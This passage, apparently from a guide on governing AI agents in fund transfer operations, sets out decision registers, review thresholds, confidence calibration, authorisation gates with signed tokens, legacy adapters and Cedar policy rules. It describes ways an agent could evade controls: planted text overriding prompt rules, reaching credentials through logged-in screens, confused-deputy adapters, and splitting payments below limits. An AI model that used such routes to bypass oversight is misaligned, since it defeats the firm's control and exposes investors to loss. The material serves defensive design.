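| Pay a redemption to a long-standing account | Sometimes | Whatever the firm can't recover | None | Within days | AI alone with later sampling up to a set amount, a person signs above it |
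| Waive the dealing cut-off for a late order | Only by compensating those who lost | The price difference, at other investors' expense | None | Perhaps at the audit | Refused for everyone |
| Tell an investor their balance | A wrong figure, yes | Small, unless the caller is someone else | None | When the investor checks | AI alone with later sampling |
| Decide a complaint | With difficulty | Compensation and the investor's trust | Wide | When the investor takes it further | Person only |

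The entry on sanctioned names may change as the evidence improves. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) compared language models with the spelling-based methods that screening systems often use, testing each model on 2,756 pairs of names or addresses. On average, the larger models raised 92% fewer false alarms than the best spelling-based method and detected 11% more true matches. But the names all belonged to organisations. The study excluded individuals because the sanctions lists contain many phonetic transliterations of their names, which are the names that cause trouble in a fund with individual investors. For now, the result supports letting an AI prepare the comparison, with a person signing off.

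The cut-off is the time by which an order must arrive to receive that day's price. Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the CSSF (2004), prohibits late trading, in which a fund accepts an order after the cut-off and still gives it that day's price. By then, the investor may know news that the price doesn't yet reflect. A manager therefore can't waive the cut-off, and the decision register shouldn't offer anyone that option. Judgement is needed when the investor placed the order in time but an intermediary passed it on late, because the order may still receive that day's price. An AI can collect the timestamps, and a person can sign off that they convincingly show that the investor ordered in time.

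When a fixed rule is automated, someone also has to maintain its settings. CSSF's *Late trading and market timing* (2004) reports that a malfunction during the installation of an online subscription service extended the cut-off for electronic orders. The software presumably applied the wrong cut-off to every customer.

### Setting an amount for payments

For redemptions to a long-standing account, the firm still has to choose the amount above which a person signs. A review costs money whether or not the payment is wrong, so it should pay for itself in prevented losses. Let *p* be the share of instructions that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, *c* the cost of a review and *L* the expected loss from an error that goes through. Review pays when:

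*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, or *L* > *c* / (*p* × *d*)

Suppose that 0.2% of instructions are wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of errors, and each review takes nine minutes at €40 an hour, which comes to €6. The reviewer then catches one error in every 625 reviews, which together cost €3,750, so review pays when the expected loss per error exceeds that amount.

The firm rarely loses the full amount of a misdirected payment, because the bank or an honest recipient may return the money. If it loses a quarter of the amount on average, the threshold is €3,750 divided by 0.25, or €15,000.

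*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a similar rule for an AI that must choose between acting and asking a person. The AI should ask when its probability of being wrong is above the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. The model assumes that the person is always right, and with such a reviewer the threshold in this example would be €12,000.

The result is sensitive to the inputs, all of which are invented here. The next table changes one or two at a time.

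| Assumption | Payment above which review pays |
|---|---|
| Original figures | €15,000 |
| The reviewer catches only 40% of errors | €30,000 |
| Only 0.05% of instructions are wrong | €60,000 |
| The firm recovers nothing from a misdirected payment | €3,750 |
| The bank details changed recently, and 2% of such instructions are wrong | €1,500 |

In the second row, careless reviewing raises the threshold, so a firm that followed the formula blindly would respond to bad reviews by doing fewer of them. It should improve the reviews first. As the last row shows, a single threshold for all payments wastes reviewers' time on payments to accounts that have been in use for years and lets smaller payments to new accounts through without review.

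The same calculation can test the hypothetical firm's rule that payments above €100,000 need two approvals. After the first review, 0.04% of payments are still wrong. If the second reviewer catches 80% of those, a second approval saves more than it costs on payments above €75,000. If the second reviewer catches only half, perhaps because both people look at the same screen, that figure rises to €120,000. The firm's €100,000 threshold is therefore reasonable, provided the second reviewer does more than repeat the first one's work.

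The least reliable input is usually the share of errors that reviewers catch, because a firm doesn't automatically learn about the errors they miss. The share of wrong instructions can also shift once a thief learns the threshold and asks for an amount just below it, such as €14,900. Random checks below the threshold help with both problems.

### Where the arithmetic stops

The formula as used here compares the firm's costs with its own losses. This is tolerable for a misdirected payment if the firm compensates the investor in full, but the formula fails when the investor bears a loss that never appears in the firm's accounts.

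Suppose a firm expects to earn €600 in fees from each new investor, 3% of its refusals are wrong, and a reviewer would catch 80% of those. Reviewing a refusal is then worth an average of €14.40 to the firm. A careful review takes an hour and costs €40, so the firm would save money by refusing people automatically. But a refused applicant may lose their only convenient way to save for retirement, and from July 2027 EU law requires a person to be meaningfully involved in the refusal.

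A firm could add an estimate of the applicant's loss to the formula, and it would probably make better decisions if it did. But an applicant who has a right to have a person reconsider the decision keeps that right even if reconsideration changes only one case in a thousand. The formula doesn't work for legal duties either, because a firm that multiplied the fine for a breach by the chance of discovery would find it profitable to break the law whenever supervisors were too busy to notice.

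Some rules explicitly exclude this kind of trade-off. Luxembourg tolerates small errors in calculating a fund's price, but under a circular in effect since 1 January 2025 (CSSF, 2024), that tolerance doesn't apply when a fund gives an order the wrong day's price. The fund has to correct all such orders. Under CSSF guidelines, the party that caused the error generally has to pay for it, so a transfer agent can't treat cut-off errors as a negligible expense.

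### Decisions hidden in other steps

A decision register can assign every important decision to a person and still leave the AI in charge of some of them. This happens most easily when the AI chooses which cases people see. *Rethinking alternative investment operations*, a Deloitte article by Chollet, Zatorski and O'Mahony, describes agents that carry out a reporting cycle and "escalate only true exceptions to a human". In this design, the agent decides what counts as a true exception.

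Suppose an agent prepares 10,000 payments, of which 20 are wrong. It flags 300 for review, including 12 of the wrong ones, and the reviewers catch 80% of those 12. The process catches fewer than half of the errors, though the reviewers may feel that they are doing well. The other eight wrong payments go out unreviewed, and reviewing the 300 more carefully wouldn't catch them.

Selection is still useful. In this example, 4% of the flagged payments are wrong, so reviewing them is worth the cost above €750. About 0.08% of the unflagged payments are wrong, so reviewing those is worth the cost only above roughly €36,000. Allen and Hatfield also tested a form of selection, in which simple matching handled the clear cases and language models examined only the uncertain ones. It cut the running time by 45% without losing accuracy. But they knew the right answer to every case. A transfer agent doesn't,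 so it has to check a random sample of unflagged payments to learn their error rate, and the AI must have no influence over which payments are chosen.

A summary can settle an outcome just as firmly. For example, the AI reduces a 60-page file on the source of an applicant's wealth to one line: "Sale of family business, contract on file." It leaves out that the buyer was the applicant's brother and paid three times the value shown in the accounts. Relying on that line, the compliance officer accepts the applicant. The decision register lists this as "person only", but the summary gave the officer no reason to refuse.

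Such a summary needs its own entry. A good test is whether the officer could have reached the opposite conclusion using only what was on the screen. If not, the AI has in effect made a recommendation, and the entry should require the officer to open the sale contract and the accounts before deciding. This uses up much of the time that the summary saved. For routine files a firm may accept the risk and check only a sample of the summaries, but saving 20 minutes doesn't justify that risk when the source of wealth is unusual.

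Small steps can also add up to a judgement that nobody made. On Monday, an email asks the transfer agent to update an investor's phone number, and the AI does so alone. On Wednesday, a form arrives with new bank details. A clerk calls the number on file, and the person who answers confirms the change. On Friday, a request for €180,000 comes in. Wednesday's check depended on the phone number changed on Monday, although that field had seemed the least important in the record. A step that supplies the evidence for a later check needs as much protection as the check. Alternatively, the clerk can call a number that has been on file for at least a month.

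An investor, or a thief, can ask for €14,000 three times without any single request reaching the €15,000 threshold, so the firm also needs a limit on the total over a period, which its software has to track. The CSSF combines a limit on the total with a limit per investor for a different purpose. When certain funds compensate investors for an error, an auditor has to carry out an additional check if the total exceeds €50,000 or a single investor receives more than €5,000.

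### Using the AI's confidence as a trigger

Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to their output, and the FSB draft mentions a low score as one reason for a person to intervene. Such a score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 97% of the answers with a score of 97% are right. It must also measure the relevant risk. A 99% score for reading an account number correctly may be accurate, but it doesn't measure the chance that a thief filled in the form.

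To check calibration, a firm needs cases for which it has established the right answer. It groups them by score and compares the average score in each group with the share that was right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *N*) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of cases in group b, *N* the total number of cases, acc(b) the share of group b that was right and conf(b) the group's average score. Suppose an agent matches 1,000 payments. It gives 800 of them an average score of 99%, and 97% of these are right. It gives the other 200 an average of 80%, and 60% are right. The agent is wrong three times as often as its scores indicate in the first group (3% rather than 1%) and twice as often in the second (40% rather than 20%), yet the ECE is only 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.056.

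Scores can also be far too low. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.607 for a controller that chose among many set-ups for an AI agent. The controller's score was the probability it gave to its chosen option, and this was low in nearly every case, whether or not the agent then succeeded. A firm using that score unadjusted would have sent almost every case to its staff.

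The direction of the error also varies by model and task. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as approving loans and predicting hotel cancellations, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it asked for help. The estimates were too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and situation. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual situations its estimate was up to 38 percentage points too low or 27 too high. A transfer agent should therefore check calibration separately for each decision in its register, and again whenever the vendor changes the model.

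In the same study, telling a small model that errors cost four times as much as reviews barely improved its choices about when to send a decision for review. Training it to calculate the expected cost worked almost perfectly, as long as the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, the model's output used a made-up one, and about 16% of its choices were wrong. This suggests that the firm should measure accuracy from its own records and use ordinary code to compare it with the threshold.

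Several methods give a better score than the model's own stated confidence. In content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) uses a second model to estimate whether the first is right, based on signals that include the first model's stated confidence. In a medical study, *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) derives the score from how clinicians ruled on comparable cases. A transfer agent could similarly score a payment match by the share of similar matches that its staff confirmed. An unfamiliar kind of case would then start with a low score and go to a person. But if staff approve everything, the score rises whether or not the AI is right.

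Long tasks are harder to score because an early error affects the steps that follow. Even if every step has a calibrated score, the scores don't combine into a calibrated score for the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling the results from all stages also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the task. In a redemption, the agent prepares the payment late in the task, so the firm should measure calibration at that stage.

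Large payments require more precision than any of these methods can easily provide. If the €180,000 goes to the wrong account, the expected loss on the earlier assumptions is €45,000. Skipping a €6 review then makes sense only if the chance of an error is below 0.017%. To show with 95% confidence that a score meets that standard, the firm would need about 18,000 comparable cases with no errors. Few transfer agents see that many redemptions of this size, and the model would probably change before they had collected them.

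Confidence is more useful for frequent decisions that the firm can check soon afterwards and reverse, such as reading forms or matching payments. Even there, a low score can add a review by a person, but a high score shouldn't remove one that a fixed trigger requires. Fixed triggers are conditions that ordinary software evaluates from data the AI didn't write, such as the amount or the date the bank details last changed. A trigger based on a field the AI fills in, such as "unusual request: yes/no", is just another confidence score.

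In the hypothetical case, the agent may have read everything correctly and be right to report high confidence. A rule that holds any redemption within 30 days of a change of bank details would still stop the payment. It would also stop the request for €90,000, which the two-approval rule misses.

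## Placing the check where the AI cannot act without it

A rule that holds the €180,000 payment works only if the money can't leave by another route. The firm must set up its systems so that the AI agent can propose a payment but cannot make one. Computer scientists worked out most of the requirements for this in the 1970s and 1980s, when the untrusted party was a human user or an ordinary program.

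### Principles older than AI agents

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The main danger was a legitimate user who wrote programs to get around the controls from inside. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a "reference monitor", a mechanism that compares everything a running program tries to use with what its user is authorised to use. It has to meet three conditions:

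- nobody can tamper with it
- it runs every time
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test whether it is correct

Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate the operating systems of the day, which had 100,000 instructions or more. A gate that checks payments can be far smaller. A large language model has billions of parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them what it will do with the next email.

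Three years later, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out design principles that engineers still cite. "Complete mediation" requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. A payment check that staff switch off for a weekend migration violates this principle. "Separation of privilege" means requiring two keys where feasible, as banks do for safe-deposit boxes, and giving them to different people or programs so that no single mistake or deception is enough to defeat the protection.

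Clark and Wilson brought commercial needs into the discussion in 1987, arguing that earlier research had favoured secrecy, which the military needed, over integrity, the protection of data against improper changes. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, the record of a meeting about their paper, summarises their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. A well-formed transaction changes data only through a procedure that keeps it consistent. For example, a redemption should both cancel the units and create the matching debt to the investor, or do neither.

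Maker-checker is based on separation of duties, which works best when applied to each instruction rather than each job. A clerk may then prepare one redemption and approve a colleague's in the same morning. The software therefore has to store who prepared every instruction, not just a list of job titles.

### Why a prompt can't do this job

A rule in the agent's prompt meets none of Anderson's conditions. An outsider can interfere with it through an email, nothing forces the model to apply it every time, and the model is too large to analyse.

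*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about prompts and also finds gaps in the usual alternatives. Access rights block actions but usually don't take into account what the agent did earlier, so an agent that may read customer records and send emails could leak the records. Checks inside the agent's own software run under the agent's authority, and an agent that can write code might bypass them. Human approval needs another mechanism to decide when to ask for it and what to show the approver. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but a firm can confirm most of these points by examining its own set-up.

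In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested live models and found that the effect of prompt-level safeguards varied by model. An external check, by contrast, kept actions within their permitted scope, though it did not establish whether a permitted action was right.

### From a proposal to a payment

The natural place for the check is the point where the model's output is about to become an action in another system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats this point as the basic unit of security for agents. It distinguishes authentication, which establishes who sent a request, from authorisation, which determines whether the sender may do what the request asks for. A valid login establishes only who sent the request, so the transfer agent may be certain that its own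 AI agent requested a €180,000 payment and still have no reason to allow it.

The first step is to give the AI agent no password, key or open session for changing the register or paying through the bank. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes the same arrangement for agents that handle refunds and payments, where the model can only propose actions. The agent still has to read investors' records, so the firm gives it a separate read-only account. The firm also has to look for credentials the agent could find by itself, for instance in a configuration file or in a browser where a clerk is logged in. If the agent can run code on the server where the payment key is stored, it effectively has the key.

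The agent produces a typed instruction, which is a form with fixed fields. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) call this a "financial action intent" in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, a study from University College London (UCL). For a payment, the fields would include the amount, the currency, the recipient's account, the payment route and the identity of the agent. Software can compare a number in an amount field with a limit, but it can't reliably do this with a sentence in an email. The agent may attach the model's rationale, but the rationale does not affect the gate's check.

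The gate is ordinary code on a machine that the agent can't alter. It looks up the facts it needs, such as when the bank details last changed, and applies the firm's rules, which people write and approve separately. Then it returns an authorisation token or a refusal, each with a reason code. If only a person's approval is missing, the gate holds the instruction until someone approves or rejects it.

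A limit on total payments over a period can fail when requests arrive together. If an investor with a weekly limit of €15,000 has received nothing that week, and two requests for €14,000 each arrive at once, a gate that counts only payments already made will let both through. The gate should add the first €14,000 to the total as soon as it issues a token, and subtract it if the token expires unused. This is the simplest case of limiting the combined effect of several actions, which Surapani and colleagues name as one of the main unsolved problems in the field.

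The token is a short signed record containing an expiry time, a number that is used only once, and a hash of the instruction. A hash is a fingerprint calculated from the content, so changing one digit of the account number produces a different hash. The gate signs the token with a private key. The payment system has only the matching public key, which can verify tokens but not create them.

Gong and colleagues express the payment system's part in two conditions. The first states when it may carry out an instruction *I* at time *t*:

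Execute(*I*, *t*) = 1 ⇔ Verify(*τ*) = 1 ∧ Bind(*τ*, *h*(*I*)) = 1 ∧ *t* < *t*<sub>exp</sub> ∧ Unused(*n*<sub>*τ*</sub>) = 1

In words, the system executes the instruction if, and only if, the token *τ* is genuine, its hash matches the hash *h*(*I*) of this exact instruction, the expiry time *t*<sub>exp</sub> hasn't passed, and nobody has used the token's number *n*<sub>*τ*</sub> before. The other condition applies once the system has accepted the instruction:

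Execute(*I*, *t*) = 1 ⇒ Used(*n*<sub>*τ*</sub>) ← 1

The system has to execute the instruction and mark the number as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of a token that arrive within a few milliseconds of each other could both pass the check before the system has marked either.

It is easy to mark the token as used and record the transaction in one step inside a single database, but the transfer agent can't combine its database entry with a bank's transfer that way. It can mark the token as used first and then send the payment with the token's number as a reference. If the connection fails in between, the payment may be missing, but the firm hasn't paid twice. Staff can ask the bank whether it received that reference before anyone tries again.

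The firm also has to set one format for each field before hashing, because "180000", "180,000.00" and "180.000,00" can mean the same amount but give different hashes. Otherwise, the payment system will refuse legitimate payments, and somebody will be tempted to turn off the comparison.

A matching hash also offers little protection if the instruction points to information stored elsewhere. An instruction to pay "the account on file" has the same hash before and after somebody changes that account. Two people could approve it at 11:00, a thief could change the account at 11:20, and the payment at 11:30 would pass every test above. The instruction should therefore contain the full account number. *Insuring Every Action* goes further and puts a hash of the data used to make the decision into the token. If the data changes before execution, the token is no longer valid for that action and the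 decision has to start again.

### What the UCL experiment tested

Gong and colleagues built a prototype of this design and compared it with two weaker ones on 48 fixed test cases they had written, twelve each for treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. Each area had two legitimate scenarios, nine unauthorised attempts and one payment for a service that was never delivered. The unauthorised attempts included amounts above a limit, missing approvals, outdated rules, changes made after the check and reuse of an old permission.

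In the "direct agent" design, the agent could reach the executing system with no independent check. The "prompt policy" design ran the usual checks beforehand, in the software that coordinates the agent, but had no token and no later verification. The third, full design had a separate gate and a token that the executing system verified itself.

| Design | Unauthorised attempts let through (of 36) | Legitimate cases accepted (of 8) | Missing services wrongly marked as complete (of 4) |
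|---|---|---|---|
| Direct agent | 36 | 8 | 4 |
| Prompt policy | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Separate gate and token | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The prompt-policy design (middle row) stopped the 16 cases with excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired mandates or missing approvals, but it failed in 20 others. Four of these involved outdated rules, and in another four, planted text overrode the instructions. The other 12 went wrong after the check. Eight changed the recipient or payment route, and four reused a permission. Better rules wouldn't have caught those 12 because the design had no check at the point of execution.

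The experiment does not measure how often a real agent would misbehave, because no language model took part. Even the prompt-policy design was a program with fixed behaviour, so its 56% failure rate depends on which cases the researchers chose and how they defined the design. They also wrote the gate that passed the test, and they acknowledge that rates of exactly zero or 100% are to be expected when a mechanism is either compulsory or absent. The prototype left out stolen keys, colluding staff, simultaneous requests and a compromised gate. Eight legitimate cases are too few to estimate how often the gate would block honest investors. The test does show that the parts work together and that each one stops the kind of failure it was designed to stop.

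Experiments with live models give some further support. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, tested a layer that derives a short-lived certificate from the user's trusted request, limits the agent's tools to match it, and checks each proposed effect before execution. In 306 end-to-end trials, the full set-up completed no unsafe action, though it accepted unsafe drafts at rates between 9% and 27%. Removing these drafts made the system substantially less useful. For a transfer agent, an unsafe draft would be a wrong instruction waiting for sign-off, so a gate that blocks every unsafe action may still send approvers quite a few bad proposals.

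Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditable Agents* that Aegis, a gate that allows, blocks or holds each call by an agent, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while the model itself typically takes between one and 30 seconds. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its own test set (unrelated to the 48 UCL cases), but it also wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At 10,000 instructions a day, that rate would mean 120 needless interruptions. A gate that only compares typed fields with fixed rules should make fewer such mistakes than Aegis, which searches the text of each call for signs of risk.

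### The €180,000 redemption at the gate

In the hypothetical case, somebody changed the investor's bank details on Wednesday and the redemption request arrives on Friday. Both the two-approval rule and the 30-day hold apply, and the hold ends only when a clerk has confirmed the change with the investor. If the request is genuine, the payment goes like this:

1. At 10:02, the agent reads the email and submits an instruction to pay €180,000.00 to the new account, whose number it writes out in full.
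2. The gate confirms that the fields are valid and that the agent may propose redemption payments. It reads the date of the last change from the register, holds the instruction and records two reasons: recent change of bank details, and two approvals missing. There is no token yet, so the payment system has nothing to accept.
3. At 10:40, a clerk calls the investor on a number that has been on file for more than a month. The investor confirms the new account, and the clerk records the call and approves the instruction.
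4. At 11:15, a second employee approves the same instruction. The gate repeats all its checks, because the register may have changed since 10:02. It then issues a token that expires after ten minutes.
5. At 11:16, the payment system verifies the token, recalculates the hash, marks the token's number as used and sends the payment to the bank.

The agent can't speed this up by submitting the instruction again, since the gate would find the same facts. Splitting the payment in two wouldn't help, because the 30-day hold applies to any amount. If a software fault replaces the account number after 11:15, the hash no longer matches and the payment system rejects the payment. It also rejects the token if the agent sends it a second time, because the token's number has already been used.

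Suppose the clerk notices during the call that the investor wanted €18,000, and corrects the amount. This creates a new instruction with a new hash, so no earlier approval applies to it. The clerk is now its maker, and somebody else has to approve it. If approvals still applied after small corrections, the gate would need a rule for which corrections count as small, and changing a single digit can redirect the whole payment.

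If the investor says they never asked for the money, the clerk refuses the instruction and the gate closes it permanently. But the new account number is still in the register, and next month's distribution would go there. The refusal should also block the account until somebody has restored the old details.

The order to redeem and the payment of the proceeds need separate instructions. If the gate held the order as well, an honest investor might miss the cut-off and receive another day's price. This transfer agent accepts the order at Friday's price and holds only the payment. If the order turns out to be false, the firm has to restore the units, which costs €3,600 if the price has since risen by 2%.

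None of these steps confirms who answered the phone. If a thief has also taken over the older number, the gate will work as designed and still release the payment.

### Connecting older systems

A register written decades ago has no function for verifying tokens. The usual remedy is an adapter, a small program that verifies the token and then operates the old system. Only the adapter holds credentials for the old system.

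An adapter like this can do almost anything in the register, so it must act only on authorised requests. Otherwise it can become what security engineers call a "confused deputy", which Surapani and colleagues describe as an intermediary acting with authority that the original requester may not have. If the adapter accepts any request from inside the firm's network, the agent regains through it all the access that the firm took away. The adapter should require a valid token even for requests from a familiar machine.

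**Batch files.** Many payment systems collect a file of payments from a folder at a fixed hour. The adapter should be the only program that can write to this folder, and it should build the file only from instructions with valid tokens. The file may wait there for hours, so the firm also needs to detect changes to it. Operations teams often compare the number of payments and their total. This reveals an added payment but not a changed account number, which leaves both figures the same. A signature on the whole file would reveal that change if the receiving system can verify signatures. If it can't, the firm can compare the bank's list of received payments with its own, including account numbers, before the bank executes them.

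**Shared logins.** In some firms, a whole team and several automated scripts use one login for the register. The register then records the same user for every change, so nobody can tell the agent's changes from a clerk's, and maker-checker cannot confirm that a second person approved them. The firm should give every employee a personal login and reserve the one with broad permissions for the adapter. It also has to change the old password, which is probably still stored in forgotten scripts.

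Some old systems can be operated only through their screens. Firms have long used software robots that type into the fields as a clerk would, and newer AI agents can do this without a prepared script. An agent that controls a logged-in screen effectively has a credential, even if it was never given the password. It is safer to leave the typing to a fixed script that starts only with a valid token. Before submitting the entry, the script reads the values back from the confirmation screen and compares them with the instruction. It stops if they don't match, for example because the old system has cut off the last two digits of an account number or a new version has moved a field.

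**Email instructions.** A custodian, the bank that holds a fund's assets, may still accept payment instructions as signed PDFs by email. An agent that can send email can then move money, although the permission looks harmless on a list of the agent's rights. Blocking the agent from emailing the bank helps, but an employee may still forward its draft. The firm can arrange for the bank to accept instructions only through a channel that requires a separate login, which the agent doesn't have. If the bank can't offer such a channel, it can call a named employee at the firm to confirm each instruction before paying.

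Firms tend to discover such routes late because they start by listing what the AI is supposed to use. It is safer to start with the register and each bank account, and list every way a change or payment can be made, including month-end corrections, emergency access and the supplier's remote maintenance. Staff then ask which of these the agent could reach, directly or through another program.

### Where to put the gate

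A firm can put the check in the vendor's workflow software, in its own gateway, or in the system that executes the instruction. Surapani and colleagues applied their requirements to three set-ups that organisations can deploy today and showed that the outcome depends on where the check is placed.

| Position | What it covers | Who can change it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's workflow | Instructions that pass through the vendor's product | The vendor | The same company controls the AI and the check |
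| Firm's own gateway | All agents and vendors whose traffic goes through it | The firm | Any route around the gateway escapes the check |
| Register or payment system | Every change to that system, including those made by staff | The firm or the system's supplier | Old systems are hard to alter, and each protects only itself |

The vendor's version of the check is the quickest to install and often the most convenient, because the software already has the case file and the approver's screen. It is much better than an instruction in a prompt, but the vendor's product needs the firm's credentials to pay anyone, so a fault in the product can affect both the check and the payment. An update could also change the behaviour of both the check and the model at the same time.

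*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that runs outside the agent's machine. Each user signs messages with a personal key, and the agent's software has a separate token that never stands for a user. Every tool call must carry the identifier of the verified message that led to it. The gateway fetches the credentials for a call only after authorising it. Much investor servicing work begins with an email from an investor, who isn't a user of the firm's systems and has no key. The agent would then act under an identity that the firm has set up for automated work, with narrower rights than an employee's.

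A check in the register itself is the hardest to avoid, because even an employee making changes by hand has to pass it. But the register may not store the sanctions results or the record of the phone call, and it doesn't control the bank account. The strongest arrangement is therefore for the gateway to decide, with all the information in one place, and for both the register and the payment system to verify the token before they act. The register then rejects any request that bypasses the gateway, because it has no token.

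A small transfer agent that rents all its systems from one vendor may not be able to build any of this. It probably already has a simpler check in its bank's payment portal, since many portals let one user prepare a payment and require another to release it. The firm can let the vendor's software prepare payments but allow only its own staff to release them, on devices the vendor can't reach, so that the AI can't release the money. Setting this up may take an afternoon. The portal won't check when the bank details last changed, so staff have to check that in the register.

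### When the gate is down

The gate will sometimes fail, or lose its connection to the sanctions list or the register. A gate that fails open lets instructions through when it can't check them, so a thief would only have to wait for an outage or cause one. Gong and colleagues require their gate to fail closed, which means it issues no token if it can't verify an approval, a rule or another material fact.

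Failing closed also harms some investors. A system that works 99.9% of the time is out of service for almost nine hours a year, and those hours may fall on the day an investor needs €180,000 to complete a house purchase. The firm can limit the damage by holding instructions instead of rejecting them. It should also keep recording when orders arrive, in a separate system if necessary, because an investor who ordered before the cut-off is entitled to that day's price even if the gate was down. If only the sanctions service is down, the gate can still release instructions that don't depend on it, such as a corrected postal address.

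Urgent payments need a manual route that the firm prepares in advance. Gong and colleagues want the firm to specify who may authorise payments, what evidence they must keep and how it will later reconcile the payments with its normal records. Otherwise, people improvise under pressure and tend to keep using the improvised method after the outage. In a workable version, two named managers might open the route for one day, and two employees would release each payment in the bank's portal after checking the bank details and the approvals on paper. The AI agent should have no part in this, because an agent that could declare an emergency could bypass the gate.

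The risk of paying twice is greatest when the gate comes back online. The original instruction for the house buyer's €180,000 is still in the queue, approved, even though the money went out through the portal at noon. Before the gate issues any tokens, staff should enter the manual payments and cancel the matching instructions. Each payment and its instruction need the same order number, since matching on amounts and names alone can produce false matches.

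Even a working gate can't immediately cancel the tokens it has issued. If the firm suspends an agent at 14:00, a token issued at 13:58 with a ten-minute life remains valid until 14:08. The payment system could check every token with the gate before paying, but then payments would stop whenever it couldn't reach the gate. Short lifetimes are a reasonable compromise for ordinary payments, and the extra check may be worth the delay for very large ones.

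The signing key needs more protection than anything else in the design, because whoever has it can create a valid token for any payment. The firm should keep the key in a hardware device that signs tokens without revealing it, and require two people to replace the key or install a new version of the gate. If the AI's vendor holds the key, the firm is again trusting one company both to propose payments and to authorize them.

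## Writing the rules as code and controlling changes to them

Before the gate can apply the decision register, someone has to turn the register's wording into conditions that a program can test. For example, one entry lets the AI pay redemptions "to a long-standing account" up to a set amount. The programmer needs to know whether an account becomes long-standing 30 days after the change or 30 days after the investor confirmed the change, whether the amount includes fees, and which exchange rate applies to a payment in dollars. Without those answers, the programmer has to guess, and the gate will apply the guess as the firm's policy.

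### From a register entry to a rule

A policy engine is a program that compares a request with written rules and returns a decision. The rules sit in their own files, so staff can read and edit them without changing the software that moves the money. Two well-known engines are Open Policy Agent (OPA), whose rules are written in the language Rego, and Cedar, which Amazon developed. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) classes OPA as a general-purpose tool and Cedar as a language for authorisation.

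Each Cedar rule specifies who is permitted or forbidden to do what to which resource, and can add conditions with "when" or "unless" (*AutoCedar*, 2026). According to *Cedar* (2024), a request fails if no rule permits it, and a single prohibition overrides any number of permissions.

The rule below covers redemption payments at the hypothetical firm. It leaves out the single signature that the register may require for smaller amounts. The gate fills in everything marked "context" from the register and its own records, never from the agent's text.

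```
// Release a redemption payment now
permit (
  principal == Agent::"redemptions",
  action == Action::"release",
  resource
)
when {
  // Bank details unchanged for more than 30 days,
  // or a clerk has confirmed the change with the investor
  (context.daysSinceBankChange > 30 || context.changeConfirmed) &&

  // At most €100,000 (amounts are in cents) ...
  (context.amount <= 10000000 ||

   // ... or two different approvers, neither of them the preparer
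   (context has approver1 && context has approver2 &&
    context.approver1 != context.approver2 &&
    context.approver1 != context.preparer &&
    context.approver2 != context.preparer))
};
```

Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", but the gate also needs a third result, hold. The gate first checks whether it may release the payment now. If not, it checks a second rule to see whether the payment may wait for a person. If that rule allows it, the gate holds the payment; otherwise, it refuses it. On Friday at 10:02, the €180,000 payment fails the rule above because the bank details changed two days earlier and nobody has approved anything, but the second rule lets it wait. If the firm had blocked the account after a reported fraud, the second rule would also return "deny", and the gate would refuse the payment. Other designs return more than allow or deny. Raghav and colleagues propose one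 in which a decision comes with a list of obligations, such as obtaining human approval.

Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error, such as one caused by a missing fact, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). That is safe for the rule above, because if the register doesn't supply the date of the last change, nothing permits the payment. But if the firm had written the same condition as a prohibition, "forbid if the details changed in the last 30 days", the missing date would switch off the prohibition, and some other rule might let the payment through. Conditions that every payment must meet therefore belong in the permission. Prohibitions suit absolute bans based on a fact the gate always has, such as a block on an account.

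Cedar can also catch misspelt fields before release by checking rules against a schema, which lists the facts and actions the rules may mention. This check can't detect a wrong date supplied by the register.

### Three redemptions of €40,000

The sample rule has a gap. Someone who asks for €40,000 on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday stays below €100,000 each time, and takes out €120,000 without the two approvals. To close the gap, the firm can replace the amount condition with this one:

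`context.amount + context.sevenDayTotal <= 10000000`

Thursday's request now brings the total to €120,000, so the gate holds it. The seven-day window should roll forward, because a limit per calendar week would allow €80,000 on Sunday and another €80,000 on Monday. The firm also needs a total for each destination account. Otherwise, a thief who has redirected three investors' payments to one account could take €40,000 from each.

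Kaptein and colleagues describe the general form of rules that depend on earlier events:

π<sub>j</sub>(*A*, *P*<sub>i</sub>, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

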